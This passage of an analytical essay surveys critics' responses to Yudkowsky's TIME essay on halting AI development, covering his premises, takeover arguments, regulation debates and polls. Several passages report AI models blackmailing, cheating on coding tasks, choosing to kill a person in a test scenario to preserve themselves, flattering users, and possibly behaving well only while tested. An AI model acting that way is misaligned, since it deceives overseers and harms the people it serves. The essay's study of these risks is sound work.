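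None of these writers discussed premise 4, that there is no second try. This is surprising, because the premise is Yudkowsky's reason for rejecting trial and error. He wrote that if people held AI to the standards of a bridge for a couple of thousand cars, "the entire field would be shut down tomorrow". A critic could have answered that engineers learned those standards partly from bridges that fell down, and asked whether AI developers could similarly learn from small failures.

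They also didn't address premise 5, though it is easy to criticize. Yudkowsky suggested that safety could take 30 years or more because AI itself had taken more than 60. But the time one problem took is weak evidence of how long another will take. Alignment might go faster, because the first AI researchers worked with computers weaker than a modern watch and alignment researchers have much better tools. It might also be a harder problem and take a century. Noonan and Ferguson agreed that six months was too short, but Noonan thought so because she distrusted the companies, and Ferguson because he was thinking about diplomacy.

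Most of the writers argued against premise 6, the part of the essay that depends most on the rest, and many of their arguments were good. One commenter in the forum thread that jacquesthibs started described this dependence. They wrote that someone who thinks doom is more than 99 percent likely should accept a much greater risk of nuclear war, but that for anyone who puts the likelihood below 20 percent, the plan is "absolutely insane".

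The table shows how twelve responses treated the six premises. "Granted" means the writer agreed with a premise or repeated it without objecting. "Argued" means the writer gave a reason against it, and "dismissed" means the writer rejected it with only a label or an assertion. A dash means the writer did not address the premise.

| Writer | 1. No clear warning | 2. Nobody can make it care | 3. It would win | 4. No second try | 5. Decades of work | 6. Enforced halt |
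|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | – | Granted | Argued | – | – | Argued |
| Noonan | – | Dismissed | – | – | – | – |
| City Journal | Granted | Granted | – | – | – | Argued |
| Freedland | – | Granted | Granted | – | – | – |
| Douthat | – | – | Argued | – | – | Argued |
| The Economist | – | – | Argued | – | – | Argued |
| Bailey | – | – | – | – | – | Argued |
| McKenzie | – | – | Argued | – | – | Argued |
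| Weiss-Blatt | – | – | Dismissed | – | – | Dismissed |
| Gault | – | – | – | – | – | Argued |
| Solana | – | Granted | Dismissed | – | – | Argued |
| Torres | – | – | – | – | – | Argued |

Some of the table's entries are judgement calls. Noonan, Douthat and the Economist's writers never mentioned Yudkowsky, so it would be unfair to fault them for not addressing his premises. The table omits Bailey's comparison with failed prophecies and Shermer's reference to the odds of dying from a bee sting because neither addresses a particular premise. Still, nobody in the table gave a reason to reject premise 2, on which most of the essay depends.

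### Aaronson's missing steps

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, answered the essay on his blog within days. He wanted a coherent reason for any shutdown. He asked the signatories of the pause letter whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, why the pause should last six months, when anyone would know that it was safe to resume, and how people who had just been ridiculing GPT as a "stochastic parrot" could now call it dangerous.

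Aaronson thought Yudkowsky could answer all four. In Aaronson's version, Yudkowsky would say that AI differs from the printing press because it could become to people what people are to orangutans. He would say that six months is far too short but better than nothing, and that training can resume when researchers understand AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why they won't do anything bad. He would also say that GPT-4 is terrifying because it is impressive. Aaronson supplied the third answer on Yudkowsky's behalf, and the essay itself never said what evidence would end the halt. Aaronson called the position "intellectually consistent, with conclusions that follow neatly from premises".

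He doubted the story itself. He has two young children and found the passage about the lost tooth moving, but he thought the chain of events from training GPT-5 to the death of all carbon-based life had "a few too many gaps." He could imagine ways to fill them, but he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from various human stupidities. He did not see why the first story was obviously a thousand or a million times more likely than the second.

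A commenter named Pat replied that Yudkowsky did not need odds like that, and arithmetic supports this. If only these two stories are possible and ruin is *r* times as likely as rescue, the probability of ruin is *r*/(*r* + 1).

| Ruin compared with rescue | Probability of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times as likely | 99.9% |
| 9 times as likely | 90% |
| Equally likely | 50% |
| One nineteenth as likely | 5% |

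Someone who found the two stories equally likely would put the chance of extinction at 50 percent, which is a reason for panic. Aaronson surely did not put it that high, since most futures are less dramatic than either story. His objection counts against Yudkowsky's claim that extinction is "the obvious thing that would happen", but it is a much weaker argument against caution, and he did not use it as one. He thought extreme caution about AI was far from absurd, and he allowed that advanced AI might one day need the same safeguards as nuclear weapons.

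Aaronson also wrote that one major human tragedy caused by an AI model might be enough to make him support a pause. That rule is sensible if disasters come in increasing sizes, but it fails if the first real disaster is also the last. Premises 1 and 4 together imply that it would be, so Aaronson was in effect betting against both.

By starting the story with GPT-5, he made the essay sound more specific than it is. Yudkowsky mentions GPT-5 only in an aside about consciousness, where he says that after another leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, nobody could justifiably say that an AI was "probably not self-aware". OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors, and none has caused the catastrophe he warned of. That does not refute him, but it counts a little against his suggestion that a lab might already be about to cross a fatal line without noticing.

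Aaronson's view had shifted by the time he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a 2025 post of the same title. He described a scene in which the book's fictional AI releases tiny machines that devour the surface of the planet almost at once. Much of him still objected that the story left out some "practical bottlenecks". But he thought a reader who agreed with even a quarter of the book would probably finish it convinced, as he was, that governments should be more careful.

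### Cowen's radical uncertainty

Tyler Cowen, whom Ferguson quoted on the pause letter, argued in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that debating such stories at all was a mistake. The post came before the TIME essay, since Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, was already quoting it on 28 March. But Cowen named Yudkowsky in it as an extreme pessimist, and his argument applies to the essay as well as any later response does.

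Cowen wrote that nearly all living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which their country was dominant and technology did not change radically. He thought AI was about to end that technological stability. He argued that nobody at the start of the printing press foresaw the scientific revolution, the wars of religion or Mao's Red Book, and that nobody foresaw where fire or fossil fuels would lead. He therefore recommended responding to predictions of extinction with "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario as unlikely. He did not want to argue back on the pessimists' terms because he thought doing so creates "an illusion of predictability".

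He also explained why intelligent people talk themselves into doom. Destruction is easier than creation, he argued, so a story about it is easier to tell. The word "boom!" is enough to describe destruction, but describing a future in which AI changes everything and life goes on requires working out how thousands of things would fit together. He thought people become more pessimistic the longer they argue. In his view, stability was ending anyway, so Americans should "take the plunge" and at least get some benefit from the upheaval.

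Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy, which he named, is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what to expect, he argued, and would not find that comforting.

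Alexander then tried to find a better version of Cowen's argument. Cowen might have been relying on a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since farming began has killed everybody. But a more intelligent species has also arisen from a less intelligent one about a dozen times, and on Alexander's account the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time. The first comparison gives a risk near 0 percent and the second a risk near 100 percent, so the argument needs a reason to choose one over the other, which Cowen had not given.

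Alexander also considered the idea that if a hundred futures are possible and extinction is only one of them, its chance must be about 1 percent. That figure depends entirely on how people divide up the futures. By listing enough other things the aliens might want to do, such as study us, trade with us, convert us or settle on Venus, anyone can get the chance of being killed below half a percent. A pessimist can raise it the same way by listing fifty ways to die.

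Alexander broke his own rule at the end of the post, where he wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as that "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 percent. But if a bloxor could be greeblic or either of two other equally mysterious things, the same reasoning would give a probability of one third. Having no information is no more reason to put the probability of extinction at 50 percent than at 1 percent.

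Cowen's account of why pessimism grows is plausible, and people who have spent years imagining disasters should probably discount their own estimates. But he was wrong to exempt his own forecasts. In the same post he predicted that the good from AI would "considerably outweigh the bad", that AI could help with other existential risks and that it might prolong American power. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, neither can Cowen. A commenter in the discussion of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* rightly argued that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. By that standard, Yudkowsky was much too sure that everyone would die, and Cowen was too relaxed about going ahead with AI.

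According to Mowshowitz, Cowen took Yudkowsky's bluntness as a sign that he was not so intelligent, and suggested that people should rethink what intelligence is and what it is good for. Mowshowitz replied that if great intelligence means hiding one's real beliefs, Cowen should consider what that implies about a very intelligent AI. Cowen's remark is mostly about Yudkowsky, but it contains the beginning of an argument against premise 3. A brilliant person can be bad at persuading people, so an AI could be very intelligent and still lack influence.

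### Does training put the right goals in?

Yudkowsky and Soares supplied the missing argument for premise 2 in their 2025 book by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection shaped animals to pass on their genes, but it produced peacocks with enormous tails and people who love ice cream, which nobody could have predicted from that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong in the same way, so that an AI rewarded for being helpful ends up with preferences that nobody chose and that have no room for people.

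Barnett and colleagues attacked the comparison in November 2025. Developers train a model by gradient descent, a procedure that measures the model's error on a batch of examples and changes every number in the model slightly to reduce that error. For one of those numbers, *w*, the rule is

new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope of the error with respect to *w*).

The slope shows whether raising *w* would make the error larger or smaller. A large model has billions of such numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them all. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is more like the way a brain learns than like evolution, and they write that "you do get what you train for." If everyone around a child considers it immoral to lend money at interest,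 they write, the child will reliably grow up thinking so too.

Quintin Pope had made a similar case against Yudkowsky in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a response to a podcast interview Yudkowsky gave before the TIME essay. Pope argued that evolution shapes the learning process indirectly and messily, through the genome, while AI researchers train the whole system and can punish it when it does something they don't want. Columnists could have cited this argument as a technical reason to doubt premise 2.

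The objection seriously weakens the comparison with evolution, but it has limits, because the formula measures error only on the training examples. Many different settings of the numbers can produce nearly the same answers on those examples and different behaviour elsewhere, just as many curves can pass through the same ten points. A developer who can adjust every number still can't tell from that alone which behaviour the model has learned. Barnett and colleagues answer that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and that it mostly behaves well. This is good evidence about ordinary situations, but much weaker evidence about a situation in which an AI could seize power and get away with it, because no AI has been in one.

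S.K. replied to Barnett and colleagues paragraph by paragraph in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, posted on LessWrong. S.K. pointed out that no known AI could take over or survive without people, so a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. To the moneylender example, S.K. answered that people raised in societies that condemn extramarital sex still have affairs. Upbringing may predict what people say is right better than it predicts what they do when tempted, and for a superhuman AI, what it does when tempted matters more.

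They also disagreed about whether today's AI systems have alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed models that blackmailed, cheated, flattered users or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues replied that these are human vices, so the list supports the theory that the models have human drives. S.K. countered that some models have shown a fascination with spirals, which few people share. S.K. also argued that human drives would be little comfort, since making AI safe might then be as hard as keeping the Germans from Nazism would have been.

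That last reply is the stronger one, because Premise 2 requires only a mind that does not care enough about people, alien or not, and history has many human examples. But Barnett and colleagues' point matters for the claim that everyone would die. Human tyrants usually want subjects, soldiers and admirers, so an AI with human vices might be a terrible ruler but less likely to kill the whole species than one that treated people only as a source of atoms.

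### One try, or many small ones?

Barnett and colleagues also examined premise 4, which the columnists had not. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone and a time after. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work on the first attempt in the second. Barnett and colleagues asked why anyone should expect such a sharp line. Their example of something in between was Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not easily take over the world. They expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and in which developers can observe problems and correct them. They write that OpenAI made its models far more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them, finding faults and fixing them, without discovering a single solution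 to alignment.

If AI ever becomes able to overpower humanity, there will be a first time that it can, even on a smooth path, and the safeguards will have to work that time. Barnett and colleagues give a reason to think that people could be well prepared for this first try, though they don't remove the need for it. The first moon landing was also a first try, but two months earlier the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

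Such a rehearsal helps only if a weaker AI behaves like the stronger one that follows. Astronauts' practice doesn't change how the moon behaves, but S.K. argued that advanced AI systems probably do know when someone is testing them, and that one with bad intentions might then behave well until it was able to win. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a parable in which it is unwise to enslave dragons, however slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows how they would respond to training. They are right that the parable isn't evidence, but a stronger AI could still behave differently from a weaker one.

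### Did the essay deserve better answers?

Yudkowsky is partly to blame for the shallow replies. He left out the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, the two arguments that explain why an AI might harm people without hating them, and gave columnists little to respond to except a prediction and a proposal. Solana complained, with some justification, that Yudkowsky "mostly avoids a clear description" of a danger he thought worth risking nuclear war to prevent.

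A longer argument might not have helped. Cowen made fun of "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories" first discussed on LessWrong eleven years earlier, and he told readers not to take the bait. Different critics thus faulted Yudkowsky for saying too little and too much. The 2025 book did not satisfy Barnett and colleagues either, who found that nearly every chapter opened with an allegory or was itself fiction. Yudkowsky had room for evidence in the book and used much of it for parables, so the shortness of a magazine essay does not fully excuse him.

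The excuse is also more reasonable for some premises than for others. A columnist could hardly be expected to guess the comparison between training and evolution. But the essay states premises 4 and 5 plainly, and a reader can ask whether small disasters would come before large ones, or whether 60 years of AI research is any guide to how long safety will take, without knowing how a neural network works. Freedland worked out for himself why an AI might find people in its way, and Aaronson wrote a blog post within days that identified the gaps. Many of the others focused more on the airstrike.

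### The premises since 2023

Solana wrote that Yudkowsky was only using "the same chatbot" as everybody else and "freaking out". That was a fair description in April 2023, but it is no longer very reassuring. In July 2025, experimental AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems set at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. DeepMind's systems had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, writing some of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

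These results bear on premises 1 and 3, which depend on a machine being able to outthink people at something much harder than chess. In 2023 many readers took that for science fiction. The City Journal writer, who had thought that AI might soon outdo the best mathematicians, was a better judge than Solana. But success at mathematics does not make an AI superhuman at nearly all intellectual tasks, or show that such an AI would win a fight. Mathematics resembles chess in the way that mattered to McKenzie, because a computer can check at once whether a step is valid, while laboratory experiments and battles give slower and less reliable feedback.

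The evidence on control is more worrying. Barnett and colleagues quote several cases from Yudkowsky and Soares's list that involve models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, models from several developers chose to kill a person to preserve themselves.

LeCun's assurance that engineers would obviously design AI systems to behave looks weak after these cases, since engineers at leading companies did not always manage it. To that extent, the cases support premise 2. The killing comes closest to what Yudkowsky feared, but the scenario was invented, and sacrificing one person in a test does not show that a model would set out to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues accept that flattery and cheating are among the most plausible risks from AI, but they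 see a huge difference between such faults and extinction.

The same cases fit poorly with premises 1 and 4, because people noticed the bad behaviour and survived to debate it. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, OpenAI withdrew the update within days. This fits the intermediate period that Barnett and colleagues expect, in which people can observe problems and adjust. Yudkowsky can no longer say that there was no warning, but he could reply that a warning helps only people who act on it, and that the next failure might not be as easy to see.

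Yudkowsky's phrase "giant inscrutable arrays" was a slight exaggeration even in 2023. Researchers had already worked out what some small groups of numbers do, for example in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and in models that recognise images. According to S.K.'s summary, one chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book argues that such techniques are still far from enough to explain why an AI does one thing and not another.

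Explaining a few parts of a model falls far short of the mathematical guarantee that Aaronson thought Yudkowsky would require. But that gap doesn't prove that the work will take 30 years, as premise 5 suggests, or that safety requires a full explanation. People breed dogs to be gentle without understanding their brains, although the stakes are lower because a failure in dog breeding cannot kill everyone.

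The claim that a superhuman AI built in this way would kill everyone remains untested. The Olympiad results show great ability in one field, and the cases of blackmail and cheating show AI models behaving in ways their makers did not want. This evidence gives readers better reasons to believe the early steps of the argument than Aaronson had in 2023. But to cause extinction, an AI would also have to have a goal that people's survival prevents, and be able to act in the physical world faster than people could respond. Aaronson could not fill in those steps, and readers still have to imagine them.

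## Was the essay used to discredit concern about AI risk in general?

Some opponents of AI regulation treated the essay's most extreme proposal as the shared view of people who worried about AI, and dismissed them all. The gaps in Yudkowsky's argument are a reason to doubt him, but not Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who came to fear AI independently and did not propose bombing datacenters.

Within days of the essay's publication, Mowshowitz defended it and complained that people were using it to discredit concern about AI risk in general. He described an attempt to answer any plain talk about extinction with "so you're one of those bad people who want to bomb things". He thought such replies implied that because Yudkowsky had said something awful, nobody else was allowed to argue that superintelligence is dangerous.

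The reply depends on the unstated assumption that anyone who believes in the danger has to support the airstrike. That assumption is wrong, so rejecting the airstrike isn't a reason to reject the danger. Freedland thought AI might kill everyone and proposed limits on computing power and training data. Aaronson thought extreme caution was far from absurd, although he doubted Yudkowsky's story.

A fairer version of the argument is that readers can reasonably trust Yudkowsky less about AI if they think his judgement about nuclear war is poor, or because his forecasts have failed. But neither is a reason to doubt Hinton's judgement.

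### Andreessen's essay

The investor Marc Andreessen published the best-known example, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, on 6 June 2023. Andreessen (2023) argued that AI would not destroy the world and might save it. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman had asked a Senate committee to license powerful AI models. Andreessen said on a podcast that he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

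Andreessen's passage on extinction doesn't name Yudkowsky, but it links to the TIME essay. He began by writing that "true believers in killer AI", some of them pioneers of the technology, wanted restrictions ranging from a ban on its development "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". The paragraph also links to news reports about Hinton leaving Google and about the pause letter. His description of the range is roughly accurate, if "nuclear war" means accepting some risk of one.

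In the next paragraph, Andreessen treated the range as a single position, which he called "so extreme" and "already calling for physical violence". Hinton and the signatories of the pause letter had not called for violence. Andreessen then reminded readers that California had produced the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family, and declared that "AI risk" had become a cult. He copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society, and inserted his own examples in brackets, including "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". Yudkowsky had not proposed such strikes in TIME, and more than two months before Andreessen wrote, he had denied wanting them.

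Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, objected to the same step when he annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay. He called Yudkowsky "scarcely a typical critic of AI" and noted that Andreessen then treated his extreme position as typical of the critics in general. Jacobs himself saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thought Andreessen had mostly called the critics names after promising to consider their arguments on their merits.

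Andreessen did offer some arguments. He asked what observation would prove the prediction wrong, a fair question that Barnett and colleagues later developed. He also called the fear of AI killing people a "category error", because a program is not alive and will no more come to life than a toaster. But a program doesn't have to be alive to beat people at chess. Jacobs pointed out that a few pages earlier Andreessen had promised every child an AI tutor that was "infinitely compassionate". A program that can act compassionately without being alive can presumably act ruthlessly too.

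Andreessen also associated AI safety with censorship. He warned against "thought police" who wanted to decide what AI may say, and he traced their cause to the movement that feared extinction. Yet he knew that the two groups had different aims, because he mentioned that the people who feared extinction were frustrated by the change of subject. Jacobs doubted that the groups overlapped much and cited Yudkowsky, who "ain't exactly woke", as a counterexample.

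### A list of extremists

Eleven months later, a think-tank primer, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), used the TIME essay more carefully. Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Adam Thierer, who had supplied the criteria for an "AI doomer" in 2023, wrote it with Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute. The primer put Yudkowsky first in a list headed "Notable Examples of Extreme Rhetoric", but it quoted his paragraph on enforcement in full, so readers could see that the airstrike was part of a policy for enforcing an agreement. It also acknowledged that AI can pose real threats and that many critics discuss it in a level-headed way.

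The rest of the list is a mixture. It includes these people:

- Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, wanted an indefinite ban on AI, largely to protect people's economic security.
- Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors feared that AI would flood human culture with illusions. They published their article five days before Yudkowsky's.
- Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argued that competition would favour selfish AI systems.
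- Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, suggested in February 2023 that activists vandalise the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the primer.
- Peggy Noonan wanted a pause of a few years and a world congress.

In the passages that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote, only Yudkowsky asks governments to be ready to attack another country's datacenter. But they say that the articles on their list, including Noonan's and Harari's, all focus on "inventing a monster" and demanding that world leaders fear it too. They took that description from Gault's VICE article, which applied it only to Yudkowsky.

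There is some reason to include Noonan on the list. In a second column, on 20 April 2023, she compared developing AI to biting the apple in the Garden of Eden and cited the TIME essay favourably. But her approval of the essay's warning doesn't show that she supported every measure in it, and her own proposal was still far milder than Yudkowsky's.

Thierer argued against a ban in June 2023 without using the essay to discredit concern about AI risk. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, his study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects global bans and pauses because major powers will not give up AI while their adversaries pursue it. It also warns that reducing one existential risk can increase another, including war. His argument is a direct objection to Yudkowsky's policy, and it would apply equally if a much more moderate person had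 proposed it.

### The California bill

In 2024 California's legislators debated SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models write safety plans and take precautions against mass casualties. It did not call for a worldwide halt or military force. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and Andreessen's firm criticized it.

When opponents attacked the bill's backers by association, they mainly linked them to effective altruism and its donors. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, the chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of supporters with ties to the movement. Other opponents brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had given money to effective altruist causes. A search found no opponents who used the airstrike sentence against the bill.

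Readers are entitled to know who pays for a campaign, and the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047, received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism. But Tan's remark doesn't help readers decide whether a large AI model could cause mass casualties or whether the bill would prevent them. It is also a poor description of the bill's supporters, who included the Hollywood actors' union and the National Organization for Women.

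Aaronson, who had found "a few too many gaps" in Yudkowsky's story, supported the bill too. He reports in *In Support of SB 1047* that it passed the state Senate 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 16. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which suggests he did not dismiss the whole worry as a cult's. The critics may still have influenced him in ways that don't appear in his veto letter.

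Officials in Washington also accused people of spreading fear. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the AI company Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Andreessen made the same charge against AI executives, but Sacks did not mention a cult or airstrikes.

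### Keeping the camps apart

In *AI Risks*, an essay that first appeared in the New York Times, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2023) divided the people who warn about AI into three factions, which they called doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers fear extinction. The reformers are concerned about harm that AI already does, such as racist policing and sexist hiring systems. The warriors are concerned about national security and competition with China.

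Under this division, nobody could use Yudkowsky to discredit a campaigner against biased hiring software. Schneier and Sanders did not mention the TIME essay or airstrikes. They sided largely with the reformers and thought talk of extinction drew attention away from existing problems. Yet they wrote that the doomsayers "mean the words they use" and that nobody should dismiss the nightmare scenarios "out of hand". Solana, by contrast, had doubted that most of the doomsayers were sincere. As a reason to think the danger manageable, Schneier and Sanders cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects people to see existential risks coming in time to change course. If he is right, premise 1, that superhuman AI may arrive without a clear warning, is false.

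They were less careful to distinguish among the doomsayers. In a few paragraphs they moved from Hinton and Bengio to Bankman-Fried, and then to Elon Musk's reported wish to limit voting to parents. In a comment on the essay on Schneier's blog, a reader called Medo asked what Musk's other policies had to do with AI risk, and wrote that the passage read like "an attempt to discredit the concern by association". Medo had a point, because Musk's ideas about voting are irrelevant to Hinton's fears, as is Yudkowsky's remark about an airstrike.

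Medo also disputed the claim that doomsayers sacrifice people alive today for the sake of the distant future, because many forecasters by then expected human-level AI within ten years.

*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* is a letter from DeepLearning.AI, the education company that Andrew Ng founded. The writer strongly disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction and respects their "intellectual honesty", but objects to organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI. Yudkowsky does fairly well by that standard, since testing his messages would probably have led him to cut the sentence about nuclear exchange.

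### Should Yudkowsky have left the sentences out?

People who shared Yudkowsky's worry disagreed about whether he had made their position easy for opponents to attack. Mowshowitz would have cut the two disputed sentences. He also thought Yudkowsky should have declined to answer some of the hypothetical questions that followed on Twitter, because people were asking them in order to collect damaging quotations. He thought at least two of Yudkowsky's answers were both wrong and unwise.

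Even so, Mowshowitz did not conclude that the essay was a mistake. He noted that "boldness and radical honesty" had brought the subject to the White House briefing room, and that it was hard to tell which blunt statements had done this and which had only caused trouble. He hoped the essay might also widen the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can discuss without seeming absurd.

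A harsher commenter on LessWrong called Yudkowsky "terrible at PR" and unable to discuss the risk without polarising people, at a time when AI risk was still mostly outside party politics. The commenter had first written that the essay called for nuclear strikes, but withdrew the claim after rereading it. Wil Perkins made the same mistake on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he warned that such messages would lead to terrorism against GPU clusters or people who work on AI. That fear resurfaced after the attack on Altman's home in 2026. Andreessen's error about nuclear strikes was therefore not just an opponent's distortion, and the fact that some of the people most familiar with Yudkowsky's ideas also made it is a good argument for clearer wording.

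Another commenter in the forum's discussion of the essay thought the harm would be limited because so many different people, from Hinton to Harari, were now talking about the risk. In this commenter's view, Yudkowsky could lose credibility without discrediting the others. A third commenter expected extreme demands to help by making moderate groups look reasonable.

Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, and there is some evidence for it. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published experiments in which people read about the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate group more when a radical group used radical tactics such as property destruction, but not when it only had a radical agenda. Yudkowsky's agenda was radical, but his tactic, writing for a magazine, was conventional, so these experiments give little reason to expect that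 his essay helped the moderates.

### Did the worry lose ground?

If critics had succeeded in making concern about AI disreputable, prominent people would probably have become reluctant to express it and politicians would probably have avoided it. It is easier to check whether that happened than to determine what the essay caused. GPT-4, ChatGPT's popularity and Hinton's resignation all shaped opinion in the same months, so nobody can know whether concern would have risen faster or more slowly without the essay.

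Prominent people continued to voice concern about AI risk after the essay. On 30 May 2023, two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about extinction signed by Altman, the heads of two other leading labs, Hinton and Bengio. The signatories ranked the risk from AI alongside nuclear war, whereas Yudkowsky had ranked it higher. They also proposed no remedy, so critics had nothing comparable to Yudkowsky's mention of airstrikes to quote. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues record that Robert Wiblin, a prominent effective altruist, declared the same day that fears of extinction had "largely won the public debate".

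The first wave of ridicule did not stop these people from signing the statement. Andreessen published his essay a week after the statement, so the signatures can't show whether his essay worked. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues see a marketing motive in executives like Altman. That might explain why he signed, but not why Hinton, who had left Google, and Bengio, a university professor, did.

Polls give no sign of a collapse in public concern either.

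| Date | Pollster | Share of American adults |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Pew Research Center | 38% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 46% somewhat or very concerned that AI could end human life |
| August 2023 | Pew Research Center | 52% more concerned than excited |
| June 2025 | Pew Research Center | 50% more concerned than excited |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 64% against developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever |

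Only the Pew figures are directly comparable, and they concern AI in general. Someone who worries about losing a job to AI counts as concerned even if they find the idea of extinction ridiculous. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superhuman AI and chose its own questions, so its 64 percent figure calls for some caution. Still, concern in Pew's surveys rose by 14 points between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023 and had barely fallen two years later.

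Mainstream strategists also began to discuss attacks on datacenters. In March 2025 Hendrycks published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Schneier and Sanders had mentioned Schmidt among their warriors, so the paper was a collaboration between two of their camps. Its central idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction", modelled on the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. If one country tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and knowing this should deter every country from trying. The three men thought this already described relations between the leading AI powers.

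| | TIME essay | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|
| Who would attack | Allies enforcing a ban | A rival state protecting itself |
| What would provoke it | A GPU cluster outside the agreement | A bid for dominance through AI |
| How | Airstrike | Cyberattack, or possibly a strike on a datacenter |
| Purpose | To stop all large training runs | To stop any one state from racing ahead |

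Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted the United States to remain competitive in AI, so they did not propose Yudkowsky's halt. They also mostly presented sabotage as something states would do in their own interest, which sounds less shocking than asking states to risk war for humanity. But an attack on a datacenter could lead to the same retaliation whatever the attacker's reason. Andreessen had cited calls for such attacks as proof that people worried about AI belonged to a cult. Less than two years later, Schmidt, a former head of Google, was discussing the attacks as ordinary deterrence.

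In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason reported that November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill is not law, and two legislators can introduce a bill that has no prospect of passing. In November, Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Yudkowsky also wanted a worldwide halt, which Congress cannot impose by itself. Still, Sanders and Casar sponsored a ban on superintelligence three years after Andreessen had listed "AI bans" among the beliefs of an apocalypse cult.

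## How was the essay used after the 2025 book and the 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home?

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which made his case at length and reached the New York Times best-seller list within three weeks. They kept the most disputed part of the TIME proposal but worded it more carefully. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes the plan, in which an international coalition would destroy rogue datacenters through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. The word "conventional" makes clear that the strikes would not be nuclear, correcting a two-year-old misreading of the essay, and the plan now includes cyberattacks and sabotage as alternatives to bombing. Yudkowsky and Soares also gave a figure that the essay lacked, proposing that nobody be allowed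 to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs without oversight.

### The book's reviewers

Some reviewers ridiculed the book much as columnists had ridiculed the essay. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual. But Tom Whipple, the science editor of the Times in London, found its claims credible and saw no way to avoid the outcome it predicted. Steven Levy of Wired thought the proposed remedies even less likely than "the idea that software will murder us all", but could not be sure that Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong.

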